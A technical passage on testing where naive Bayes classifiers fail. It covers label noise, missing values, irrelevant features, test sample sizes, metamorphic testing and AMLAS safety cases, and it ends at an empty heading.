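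Naive Bayes did surprisingly well. On breast cancer data, its score (the geometric mean of its accuracies on the two classes) fell only from 96.7% to 96.3%, while C4.5's fell from 93.5% to 51.3%. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation. Suppose each of nine yes/no features has its typical benign value in 95% of benign cases and 5% of malignant ones. After the relabelling, a typical benign case has an even chance of carrying either label. But each feature still adds 0.67 to the log-odds of "benign", and the nine together outweigh the distorted prior, so naive Bayes gives "benign" a probability of 99.5%. That is far above the 50% that would match the recorded labels, but the resulting diagnosis is correct.

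This can't be relied on. On a data set with only four features, the score fell from 94.7% to 44.1% under the same label noise.

Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, tested ten methods on 14 data sets at 12 levels of label noise. They scaled the noise to the size of the smaller class, so a level of 0.5 meant 12.5% wrong labels where that class made up 25% of the cases. Random forests did very well on clean labels but were among the worst on noisy ones. Khiops, a program that selects and weights the features of a naive Bayes classifier, did well throughout. Some of that performance may come from the weighting, which plain naive Bayes lacks.

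Hasan and Chu (2022), in *Noise in Datasets*, instead ranked random forests first among five classifiers, with naive Bayes a close second. As label noise rose from 10% to 50%, the average score of naive Bayes fell from 0.79 to 0.50 and that of random forests from 0.81 to 0.51. With random errors added to the training values, naive Bayes averaged 0.76 and random forests 0.77. Both studies ranked some form of naive Bayes near the top, but their results for random forests differ.

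Noise tolerance is a weaker reason to choose naive Bayes now that newer models also tolerate noisy labels. *TabICLv2* (2026) presents a pretrained model for tables whose performance tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods when up to half the training labels in six data sets were replaced with random ones. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that a similar model stayed robust to label noise in simulations. Linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted features as naive Bayes does, showed no robustness in one of the two simulated problems.

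Most of these experiments place the errors at random. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) notes that researchers often use random noise because it is easy to add to a clean data set. Real errors, however, tend to cluster. In one bank-marketing data set, 20 hand-written rules supplied the labels, and 26% of the labels were wrong. Errors of this kind depend on the features. If a rule labels every newsletter as spam, naive Bayes learns to classify newsletters as spam, and a test set labeled by the same rule will count those predictions as correct. To find such errors, someone has to check a sample of labels by hand for each important kind of input.

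### Leaving out a missing feature

Naive Bayes can classify an input with a missing feature by leaving its term out of the sum. If nobody knows the scan result, the correct calculation adds up the probabilities of all the possible results within each class. These always total one:

p(positive | c) + p(negative | c) = 1

The scan therefore multiplies every class's score by one, which leaves the log-odds unchanged. *A Naive Bayes Classifier for identifying Class II YSOs* (2023) uses this property to find young stars across several astronomical catalogues, even when an object appears in only some of them. It also caps each feature's influence so that a single available measurement can't push the probability of the target class above one half.

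Many other classifiers need a value in every field, so users fill the gaps with plausible guesses. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) warns that this can bias predictions. Suppose a patient has negative urine and blood tests and no scan. The log-odds of pregnancy is −0.205, a probability of 45%. Most patients at the clinic have positive scans, so filling in the most common result would raise the probability to 98.7% and change the output to "pregnant". *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016) proves that leaving the value out is optimal when values are missing at random, and gives an example where filling it in is not optimal.

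Even when the classifier correctly leaves out a missing feature, it loses information. Without any scans, it would output "pregnant" whenever either remaining test was positive. It would detect 90.3% of pregnancies, just enough to meet the 90% requirement, but 3.2% of its "pregnant" answers would be wrong. If the clinic allows at most 1% of these answers to be wrong, scans can be missing for up to about 23% of patients, provided they are missing at random.

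### When absence is evidence

Values are often missing for reasons related to the class. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer makes injury more likely.

Leaving out a missing feature is safe only if the pattern of missing values is independent of the class, given the values that are present. Suppose the clinic scans 95% of pregnant patients but only 60% of the others. The absence of a scan then adds log(0.05 / 0.40) = −2.08 to the log-odds of pregnancy. If the classifier ignores this, it gives a patient with a positive urine test, a negative blood test and no scan a 94.8% probability of pregnancy. The correct probability is 69.7%, so the output should be "not pregnant"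 if the decision threshold is higher than that. Having a scan adds 0.46 to the log-odds, whatever the result.

Naive Bayes can use a missing scan as evidence by treating "missing" as a third possible result and counting how often it occurs in each class. But if several tests are missing for the same reason, such as a patient leaving early, the classifier counts that reason several times. Training a separate model for each pattern of missing features avoids this, but ten features can produce 1,024 patterns, many of them too rare to learn from.

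Catoire and colleagues compared methods for handling missing data in simulations with a numerical outcome and up to 70% of one feature missing. Methods that used the pattern of missing values came close to the best possible predictions in all five scenarios. Standard methods that ignored the pattern came close only in the two scenarios where it carried no extra information.

The advantage depends on the reasons for missing results staying the same. If the scanner breaks down for a day, nobody gets a scan, so a missing scan gives no information about the patient. The original 94.8% is then correct, but a classifier that has learned to treat a missing scan as evidence lowers it to 69.7%. Catoire and colleagues call such a change a missingness shift, and advise weighing the extra information against this risk. The clinic can reduce the risk by recording why each result is missing, with separate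 codes for "not ordered" and "equipment failure".

### Missing values in the training data

Missing values in the training data leave some of the learned probabilities uncertain. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to check whether they could change a particular prediction. A prediction is certifiably robust if the classifier would return the same class whatever the missing values were.

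There can be exponentially many ways to fill them in, but only two extremes matter for each class. Let N be the number of training cases in the class, n the number in all classes, Eⱼ the number in the class known to share the input's value for feature j, and Mⱼ the number in the class with that value missing. The lowest and highest scores the class could get are

lowest = (N / n) × Π (Eⱼ / N)

highest = (N / n) × Π ((Eⱼ + Mⱼ) / N)

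A class's lowest score assumes that none of the missing values in its records match the input, and its highest score assumes that all of them do. The prediction is certifiably robust exactly when one class's lowest score is above every other class's highest. This test is exact because each record belongs to only one class, so one class can have its lowest score while another has its highest.

This example assumes that the same share of every feature is missing in both classes. For the patient with positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, "pregnant" can be certified until about 27% of the training values are missing if the classifier picks the more probable class. With the threshold of 0.9, the limit falls to about 7%, because the lowest score for "pregnant" has to be at least nine times the highest score for "not pregnant". These calculations, like the published formulas, use no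 smoothing, so a team that uses it should add its smoothing constants to the counts before checking.

With n training examples, d features and m classes, checking one input takes time proportional to nd + md, the same order as training the classifier. After one pass through the data to store the counts, each further input takes time proportional to md. Bian and colleagues tested the method on ten data sets, deleting between 20% and 80% of the values. For 16 inputs, storing the counts made the check roughly 10 to 20 times as fast as repeating the whole calculation, and the running time hardly depended on how much data was missing. The check was also much faster than training on 100 randomly completed data sets, and those random completions can miss one that changes the answer.

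The experiments mainly measured speed, so they don't show how many predictions a typical team could certify. Bian and colleagues also calculate the smallest number of missing training values that would make a prediction lose its guarantee. Finding this number is quick for one input but NP-complete for several inputs at once when there are at least three features.

If a prediction fails the check, the team can try to recover the missing values or refuse to answer. The extended credal classifier that Corani and Zaffalon tested can refuse automatically. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes it as a set of naive Bayes classifiers that returns a single class only if they all agree. Neither recovering values nor refusing to answer protects against values that are present but wrong.

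### How clutter adds up

An irrelevant word, one equally common in spam and legitimate mail, should have a weight of zero, but its estimated weight almost never is. Suppose the training data contain such a word about 20 times in each kind of mail. Random variation in a count of 20 gives its logarithm a variance of about 1/20. The weight is the difference between two such logarithms, so its variance is about 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1.

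If a message contains 100 such words, their variances add up to 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the relevant words put the message on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of 3, the irrelevant words reverse the decision about 17% of the time.

| Irrelevant words in the message | Occurrences of each in training, per class | Standard deviation of the total error | Chance of reversing a margin of 3 |
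|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

The errors are no longer random once training ends, and the same 100 words always shift the score in the same direction. If those words form a company's standard legal notice, the filter will misjudge either all or none of that company's messages with this margin. A test set with few such notices could easily fail to reveal the problem. People can also add clutter on purpose to mislead a classifier.

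Fan and Fan (2008) prove in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that this effect can make a classifier of this kind no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. Suppose all features are independent and normally distributed, each class has 50 training cases, and there are ten useful features whose class averages differ by 0.8 standard deviations. Their formula gives an error rate of about 11% with only the useful features. Adding irrelevant features raises the rate to 16% with 100 features in total, 32% with 1,000 and 44% with 10,000.

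Naive Bayes can tolerate many more useless features when the useful ones are stronger. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) gives an example with 1,000 features, ten of them useful, in which the classes become hard to tell apart on a plot once 200 features are included. But the class averages differ by 3 on each useful feature. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, the same formula gives naive Bayes an error rate well below 0.1% even with all 1,000. The number of features is therefore a poor operating condition unless the team also considers how strong the useful ones are.

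### Repeated passages and mixed topics

More training data makes the weights of irrelevant words more accurate, but it doesn't fix the errors caused by repeated text. Suppose positive weights favor spam, and a legitimate email starts at even odds. Its own words have a total weight of −3, and it quotes a paragraph with a weight of +1.2. With one copy of the paragraph, the total is −1.8 and the classifier is right. With three copies, a multinomial classifier counts all of them, so the total is +0.6 and it misclassifies the email as spam. Counting each word at most once per message prevents this, as does deleting quoted text, though deletion can also remove the only relevant part.

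A naive Bayes classifier can also miss a relevant passage in a document that covers several topics. Suppose a classifier for safety hazards is given a maintenance report with 900 routine words, each with a weight of −0.01, and a 60-word paragraph about a cracked pipe, in which each word has a weight of +0.1. The total is −9 + 6 = −3, so at even prior odds the classifier gives the report only a 5% probability of describing a hazard. The weights could all be correct for documents about one topic, but here the classifier counts 900 words about other things as evidence against the hazard.

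Classifying each passage separately would give the paragraph a probability of 99.8%, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of the 16 passages in a routine report has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 15% of routine reports will trigger at least one. The team should therefore set the threshold using whole reports.

The specification also has to state the right answer for a mixed document. A news article that is half sport and half politics may receive a probability of 99% for one topic, since the classifier's probabilities add up to one. If users need both topics, a separate yes/no classifier for each is a better design.

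### Choosing fewer features

Feature selection removes features that seem to carry little information about the class. Fan and Fan rank features by the two-sample t-statistic, which divides the difference between the class averages by its standard error, and keep only the highest-ranked. They prove that, under certain conditions, this finds all the important features as the sample grows. *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions* estimates how much information each feature carries about the class, accounts for the uncertainty of that estimate, and extends the calculation to data with missing values.

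If the mail filter drops every word whose weight is less than two standard errors from zero, about five of the 100 irrelevant words above remain. These have unusually large errors, so the standard deviation of the total falls by only half, to 1.6. The chance of reversing a margin of 3 still drops from 17% to about 3%.

The same rule also removes useful words. If a word has a true weight of 0.3 and occurs about 20 times per class in training, its estimated weight has a standard error of 0.32, so the filter would drop the word about 85% of the time. A message that relies on 20 such words could lose most of its evidence. A team should therefore compare several cut-offs on held-out messages, including short messages and those that depend on many weak clues.

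The team must choose the words without using the held-out messages. With 10,000 irrelevant words in the vocabulary, about 455 pass the two-standard-error rule by chance. These words will appear to separate the classes in the data used to select them, but they won't help classify new mail. In cross-validation, the team has to repeat the selection within each training portion.

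## Designing tests that map the limits

Knowing how a naive Bayes classifier can fail doesn't tell a team at what point its own classifier will stop meeting its requirements. To find that point for one operating condition, the team can take these steps:

1. State the requirement for each class and each kind of error. The three-test classifier might have to detect at least 90% of pregnancies, with at most 1% of its "pregnant" answers wrong.
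2. List the operating conditions that could affect those numbers.
3. Choose levels for each condition, including the normal one, the worst one expected in use and at least one beyond that.
4. Collect or construct labelled cases at each level.
5. Measure each kind of error separately at each level.
6. Find the two neighbouring levels between which performance drops below the requirement, and test more levels between them.
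7. Test the level the team wants to approve on fresh cases.

The last step is necessary because the worst level that passed may have passed by luck.

The requirement should come from what the whole system can tolerate. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues derive it with fault-tree analysis, which identifies the combinations of component failures that make the system fail. Suppose a mail system may lose at most one legitimate message in 1,000, and users find 80% of the messages the filter wrongly puts in the spam folder. A message is lost only if the filter misfiles it and the user doesn't find it, so the filter may misfile up to 0.5% of legitimate mail.

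Zhao and colleagues draw up the list of conditions using a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A group of experts with different backgrounds applies guide words such as "no", "too little" and "too much" to each part of the system. For the text of an email, "no" could mean a message that contains only a picture, "too little" a very short message, and "too much" a long thread full of quoted replies.

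### Real, altered and simulated cases

Suppose a clinic wants to know what percentage of pregnancies the scan can miss before the three-test classifier detects fewer than 90%. It could test 200 pregnant patients using a scanner whose miss rate is near that limit. The detection rate would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Each extra point of scan misses lowers detection by only 0.53 points, so the standard error of the limit would be about four points. Halving that error would take about 800 patients.

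Altering records is much more efficient. The clinic takes the real results of 200 pregnant patients and changes positive scans to negative ones at random. The classifier still detects anyone whose urine and blood tests are both positive, so the clinic only has to estimate how often both are positive. The standard error of the limit falls to about 1.2 points.

However, changing scans at random assumes that scan misses are unrelated to the other two tests. Suppose scans mostly miss early pregnancies, when hormone levels are also low, so that only 30% of the missed patients have two positive hormone tests instead of 47%. The real limit is then 14.3%, but testing on the altered records would still give 18.8%. Approving scans that miss up to 15% of pregnancies would therefore seem cautious but would allow a miss rate above the real limit.

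Real cases include such dependence even if no one has thought of it. But bad conditions are often rare in real cases, and several things tend to change at once. A worn scanner may belong to a clinic that also has less experienced staff, so testers can't tell which caused the errors.

Simulation can supply unlimited cases with known answers, including situations that would be dangerous to create. But a simulation that uses the learned probabilities to draw each test result independently has the naive assumption built in, so it can't reveal double counting. Such a simulation is mainly useful for checking the program and trying out the test plan.

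A sensible approach is to find the approximate limit with altered records, then confirm the approved level with real cases. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, allows tests in the real system, a simulator or both. It calls for evidence from every operating scenario and for test data separate from the learning data. For a mail filter, that should also mean keeping all messages from a thread in the same set.

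### How many cases a test needs

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this falls to 5% when

n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

If a classifier makes no errors on 299 test cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. The 95% means that a classifier with a higher error rate would classify all 299 correctly less than 5% of the time.

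Testing twelve conditions this way takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 cases. But if the error rate were just above 1% in all twelve, there would be a 46% chance of at least one passing. For the 95% confidence to hold for all twelve together, each test's risk of a false pass must be at most a twelfth of 5%. That requires 546 cases per condition, or 6,552 in total.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good classifiers. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would pass a single test of 299 cases 74% of the time, and all twelve only 3% of the time. Allowing a few errors solves this, at the cost of more cases:

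| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show at most 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

With three errors allowed, the same classifier would pass all twelve tests about 91% of the time. The team has to choose the row before testing starts, because if it begins with 299 cases and adds more whenever it finds an error, the chance of passing a bad classifier rises above 5%.

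When errors occur, the upper confidence limit on the error rate is the value of p at which x errors or fewer, the number observed, would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Suppose the three-test classifier misses 12 of 200 pregnancies. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is 9.5%, so it meets the requirement to miss no more than 10%. With 13 misses, the upper limit is 10.1% and it fails. Under its design conditions, the classifier truly detects 94.7% of pregnancies, yet it would pass this test only about 73% of the time. A team that gets a failure like this should collect a new and larger sample before narrowing the operating domain.

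These calculations assume independent cases. Suppose a test contains 300 messages from 30 senders, and the filter always gets either all or none of a sender's messages right, perhaps because each sender adds a standard legal notice. The test then has only 30 independent cases, so even if the filter makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 9.5%, not 1%.

### Conditions that are harmful only together

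The limit for scan misses depends on how well the other two tests work. If the scan misses a share m of pregnancies, the urine test a share u and the blood test a share b, all independently, the three-test classifier detects

1 − m × [1 − (1 − u)(1 − b)]

With the blood test at its usual 36%, the detection rates are:

| | Urine misses 27% (normal) | Urine misses 50% | Urine misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
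| Scan misses 10% (normal) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Scan misses 15% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| Scan misses 18% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 82.0% |

The urine and blood tests back up the scan, so the worse the urine test is, the fewer scan misses the classifier can tolerate. Testing the urine test by itself doesn't show this, and the urine test seems to have no limit. The classifier would still detect 90% of pregnancies if the urine test missed every one, because the scan detects that many without help.

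Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, which would take nearly 18 million cases at 299 per combination. A pairwise design includes every pair of levels from every two conditions at least once, which here takes only 14 combinations, or 4,186 cases. The list of combinations is called a covering array. According to Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, the number of rows in such an array grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

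A small example shows what a pairwise design can miss. Suppose each test has a normal and a degraded state. In the degraded state the scan misses 14% of pregnancies, and the urine and blood tests miss 50% each. There are eight combinations, and four of them cover every pair:

| Scan | Urine | Blood | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 94.7% |
| Degraded | Degraded | Normal | 90.5% |
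| Degraded | Normal | Degraded | 91.1% |
| Normal | Degraded | Degraded | 92.5% |

All four meet the 90% requirement. With all three tests degraded, the classifier detects 89.5% and fails, but the design doesn't include that combination.

The case for pairwise designs comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and that nearly all involved six or fewer. It warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image classifiers and similar systems, explicitly assumes that failures from higher-order combinations are rare.

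Pairwise testing assumes that most failures depend on only one or two conditions, and that assumption is weaker for a naive Bayes classifier. A typical software fault appears only when certain values occur together, such as an altitude of zero and a low volume. Naive Bayes adds up evidence, so it can also fail when many conditions each shift the log-odds slightly. A team should therefore add a few combinations to the pairwise design that set every condition to its worst plausible level.

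The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose the scan and the blood test can each have three types of fault at three levels of severity. If each combination of type and severity is one value, the scan and the blood test have nine values each, and covering every pair takes 81 tests. If type and severity are separate factors, there are four factors with three values each, and nine tests cover every pair. But those nine tests may not include, for example, a severe scan fault of one particular type together with a mild blood-test fault of another.

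Lanus and Freeman also use pairs of feature values to find gaps in existing data. Their example table describes four animals by three yes/no features, which allow 12 pairs of values. The table covers ten of them (83%), but has no animal that has hair and lays eggs, and none that lays eggs and lives in the ocean. Naive Bayes still gives an answer when a pair is missing from the training data, because it learns each feature separately. But that data can't be used to check whether the two features are dependent there, so those inputs need their own tests.

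Coverage can also suggest whether a classifier will work elsewhere. In a study that Lanus and Freeman describe, an image classifier trained to find planes in Southern California did worse in Northern California, while one trained in the north worked equally well in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. The study compared only two regions, so it is weak evidence that coverage predicts performance.

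When a combination fails, the team still has to find out which condition caused it. In the table above, a failure in the second row could come from the scan, the urine test or both. The simplest way to find out is to return one condition at a time to normal and repeat the test.

### Weighting by expected use

A test that maps limits contains far more difficult cases than users will submit, so its average error rate says little about everyday performance. Zhao and colleagues instead weight each input by its probability in use, which they call the operational profile. For groups of inputs, the calculation is

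overall error rate = Σ (group's share of use) × (group's error rate)

Suppose a company tests a mail filter on equal numbers of four kinds of messages:

| Messages | Share of the test | Share of expected use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Very short | 25% | 6% | 40% |
| Long quoted threads | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly unknown words | 25% | 1% | 50% |

The average error rate in the test is 25%, but the expected rate in use is 3.4%. If the share of very short messages doubles and the share of ordinary ones falls by the same amount, the expected rate rises to 5.8%. The team can recalculate the expected rate whenever its users change, without running the test again, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same.

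An estimate of the overall rate from 1,000 messages is most precise with unequal groups, including about 480 ordinary messages and 350 very short ones, because those two groups contribute most of the uncertainty. That sample would include only about 60 messages with mostly unknown words, too few to find a limit for them. A team that needs both the overall rate and the limits should plan two samples.

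Rare dangerous cases need a separate sample for the same reason. Suppose one maintenance report in 1,000 describes a serious hazard. A random sample of 10,000 reports would contain about ten hazards, and even if the classifier found all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of hazards. Finding 299 hazards by random sampling would take about 300,000 reports.

The team has to look for hazard reports directly, for example in accident files, and measure the detection rate on those alone. It can estimate false alarms from an ordinary random sample. Accident files may also be biased, because they contain reports of hazards that someone eventually recognised, and these may be worded more clearly than reports of hazards that everybody missed.

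### Testing without knowing the right answer

All of these tests need labelled cases. Metamorphic testing doesn't, because it checks how the output changes when someone changes the input or the training data in a known way. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, applied it to the naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour programs in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. Three of their relations for naive Bayes are:

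- Changing the units of a measurement, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, in both the training data and the new case should not change the answer.
- Adding a feature that has the same value in every case should not change the answer, because it multiplies every class's score by the same number.
- Shuffling one feature's values among the training cases of a single class should not change the answer, because naive Bayes uses only the feature's overall distribution in that class.

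The last of these would change the answers of many other classifiers, since shuffling destroys any dependence between the features.

Weka's naive Bayes program broke several of the expected relations between changes to its data and changes to its output. It rounded each measurement to a multiple of the average gap between the training values. If those values are 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67, and 5 and 7 round to different numbers. If 2 is added to every value, those two measurements both round to 8. A change of units that shifts every value could therefore change the program's answer.

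The program also smoothed the class frequencies. With eight training cases and six possible classes, two of which never occurred, it gave each absent class a prior of 7% and sometimes predicted one of them. When two classes tied, it chose whichever came first in the list, so renaming the classes could change the result. Xie and colleagues treat all of this as defects. The smoothing is arguably a design choice, but users would need to know about it.

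Xie and colleagues planted 26 faults in the naive Bayes code and checked the relations on 300 random inputs. The relations detected 20 of the faults, and four of the other six had no effect on the tests. Cross-validation would have missed many of those 20. On the easiest simulated data, the correct program had an error rate of 0.07%, and seven of the detected faults changed it by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Some of these seven broke a relation in fewer than 1% of the inputs, so a test with a few dozen inputs would probably have missed them too.

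These detection rates may be too optimistic. In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) applied the same relations to Weka's nearest-neighbour program and detected only 14.8% of 709 planted faults, whereas Xie and colleagues had detected 19 of 24 (79%) in that program. Saha and Kanewala suspect that the smaller study used too narrow a selection of faults. They didn't test naive Bayes, but the same problem could affect the naive Bayes figure of 20 out of 26.

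Xie and colleagues distinguish relations that follow from the algorithm's mathematics from those that users merely expect. A program that breaks a mathematical relation has faulty code, but one that breaks an expected relation may be correct and simply use an algorithm that doesn't suit the task. In the example with two redundant sensors, an engineer would expect changing one reading to always reverse the diagnosis, but even a correct naive Bayes program breaks this relation every time.

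In *New convex-based metamorphic relations and large-scale machine learning model evaluation*, Colonval and Bouquet used both kinds on 21 scikit-learn algorithms, including four variants of naive Bayes. Five relations checked the training programs, and eight checked the resulting models' predictions. One of the eight uses the smallest convex shape around each class's training points. If a new point lies inside only one class's shape, the model should nearly always assign it to that class.

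Colonval and Bouquet trained 70,276 models, and no algorithm satisfied all 13 relations. Two algorithms gave different predictions when trained twice on the same data with the same settings, and some changed their predictions when the rows or columns were reordered. They suspect bugs, although uncontrolled randomness could explain some of the failures. The shape relation is only an expectation, and they tested it on artificial clusters, so a failure there is weak evidence of how a model would do on real data.

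Relations can also come from knowledge of the subject. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) checked whether three heart-disease models ever predicted a lower risk after an increase in blood pressure, cholesterol or age. Most did so often. For cholesterol, for instance, the violation rate ranged from 30% to 80%. But the study used only 61 test patients, and no doctors had reviewed the relations. Higher cholesterol may raise risk in general but not among patients whose other recorded features are the same.

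The study also planted a fault by reversing the sign of the blood pressure readings. The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed, and the relation didn't detect the fault. It showed only when a filter for impossible values rejected every patient, and a simple range check would have done the same.

For a plain naive Bayes classifier, a team can often prove a relation like this for all inputs, as with the if-then and monotonicity rules. Random tests are therefore most useful for the parts of the program around the classifier, such as unit conversion, handling of missing values and retraining.

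### Conditions that nobody listed

The most serious objection to this approach is that it reveals only the limits someone thought to test for. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that the relevant conditions may not be known in advance. Even if the Leeds team had tested its abdominal pain program for noise, missing findings and changed disease frequencies, it could still have missed that doctors elsewhere used the same words differently.

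One partial remedy is to search the errors for groups that nobody planned to test. The team records everything it can about each held-out case, such as the sender, the time of day and the version of the form, then looks for groups with unusually high error rates. Some will look bad by chance. If the overall error rate is 1%, a group of 50 cases would average half an error. Among 1,000 such groups, about 14 would have three or more errors by chance, but almost certainly none would have six. If a group does have six, the team should check whether the problem recurs in new cases from that group.

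This search can find only groups that the records describe. If nobody recorded which scanner produced each image, no analysis will reveal that one of them is worn. Reading the misclassified cases one by one is slow, but it can suggest conditions that no field in the records captures.

The team can also run the classifier on live cases without acting on its predictions, as a hospital should at a new site. Conditions the team didn't list will then occur as often as they do in real use. A condition that affects one case in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 3,000 cases, but the team will notice it only if someone determines the correct answers. A trial in spring also won't show how the classifier performs in winter.

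A trial can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of cases. Suppose a trial of 5,000 cases reveals 15 kinds of failure, ten of which occurred only once. The chance that the next case will show a new kind is then about 10 / 5,000, or one in 500. At 1,000 cases a day, the team should expect about two new kinds of failure on the first day of use, so it would be better to continue the trial.

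## Recording the limits for a system safety review

Once tests have located a classifier's limits, someone has to decide whether going beyond them could hurt anyone. That depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. If staff always confirm a "not pregnant" answer before acting on it, a classifier that misses 15% of pregnancies may do no harm. If doctors prescribe drugs based on that answer, a 5% miss rate may be too high.

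### From a wrong answer to harm

Suppose a hospital runs the three-test classifier before prescribing. The scan misses a pregnancy, one of the hormone tests is also negative, and the classifier outputs "not pregnant". A doctor then prescribes a drug that can damage a fetus. As a safeguard, a pharmacist asks every patient about pregnancy before handing over such a drug and catches 90% of these cases.

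If 5% of pregnant patients would be prescribed such a drug after a wrong "not pregnant", then

share of pregnancies exposed = miss rate × 0.05 × 0.10

If the hospital accepts at most one exposed pregnancy in 2,000, the classifier can miss up to 10% of pregnancies. This is one way to derive the requirement that it detect at least 90%.

This calculation depends on the pharmacist as much as on the classifier. A pharmacist who can see "not pregnant" on the patient's record may ask less carefully. If the check then catches only 60% of cases, a 10% miss rate exposes one pregnancy in 500. To compensate, the classifier would have to detect 97.5% of pregnancies, but it detects only 94.7% even under its design conditions. The reviewer should therefore ask how well the pharmacist's check works once the classifier is in use. The hospital could also hide the classifier's output until the pharmacist has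 asked about pregnancy.

### AMLAS, a method for building the safety case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for linking a learned component to the safety requirements of the system around it. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) is the first edition. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool User Guide* (2022) follows the later version 1.1, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) is the most recent detailed account.

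The method has six stages. The last column applies them to the hospital's classifier.

| Stage | What the team does | Three-test classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Pregnancies must not go unnoticed before a doctor prescribes |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements on the model | Detect at least 90% of pregnancies, even if the scan misses up to 12% |
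| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data for training, testing and verification | Records from the kinds of clinic and scanner that will be in use |
| 4. Learning | Builds candidate models and selects one | Count frequencies, choose the smoothing and the threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests the selected model independently | Measure detection among pregnancies that the scan missed |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in place and plans monitoring | Check that results reach the classifier correctly, and track scan misses |

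The team can go back to an earlier stage at any point. For example, if verification showed that the classifier could tolerate only 11% scan misses, the team would have to improve the model, collect different data or narrow the approved conditions.

The second stage is often the hardest, because it turns requirements about events in the world into requirements on a model's outputs. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Under their system analysis, the detector must find a sign on the car's route in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace these three requirements with one on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position.

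A combined score can hide a failure on one of its parts. A detector could score 0.90 while missing the sign in 8% of frames, which would break the first requirement. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that its chosen score guarantees all three original requirements. For a classifier with two outputs, keeping the error rates separate is simpler.

They also require the score to hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. To find the operational limit for fog, the team adds artificial fog to images until the score falls below 0.90. In their illustrative graph, this happens at a fog setting of 0.5. Nobody can measure that setting from a car, so the team also has to work out what visibility it corresponds to. Robustness values similarly need to be translated into error rates that a clinic can measure.

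### Why developers should not see the verification data

AMLAS uses three datasets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. They never see the third, which a separate team uses for verification.

The third set is separate because developers can fix a particular failure without fixing its cause. Suppose the developers of a mail filter learn that it misfiled a message from one bank during verification. They could add that bank's name to the vocabulary, which would improve the verification result, but the filter might still misfile messages from every other bank.

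The people who collect verification data also have a different aim. Hawkins and colleagues want them to test the model "to breaking point", using realistic cases likely to make it fail. Development data should represent every class adequately, while verification data can contain a much higher proportion of difficult cases than normal use would. For the three-test classifier, the verification data would include many early pregnancies and many patients with conflicting results.

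The separation needed between development and verification depends on how serious the consequences of failure are. For a critical system, the verification data might come from different hospitals and the testers from a different organisation. Guidance on autonomous systems from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, is less strict. It describes verification data as independent of the development team but "possibly overlapping" with the data that team used (SCSC, 2022). Any overlap would seriously weaken a test of the classifier's limits, because the classifier may do better on cases it was trained on.

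### What the team writes down

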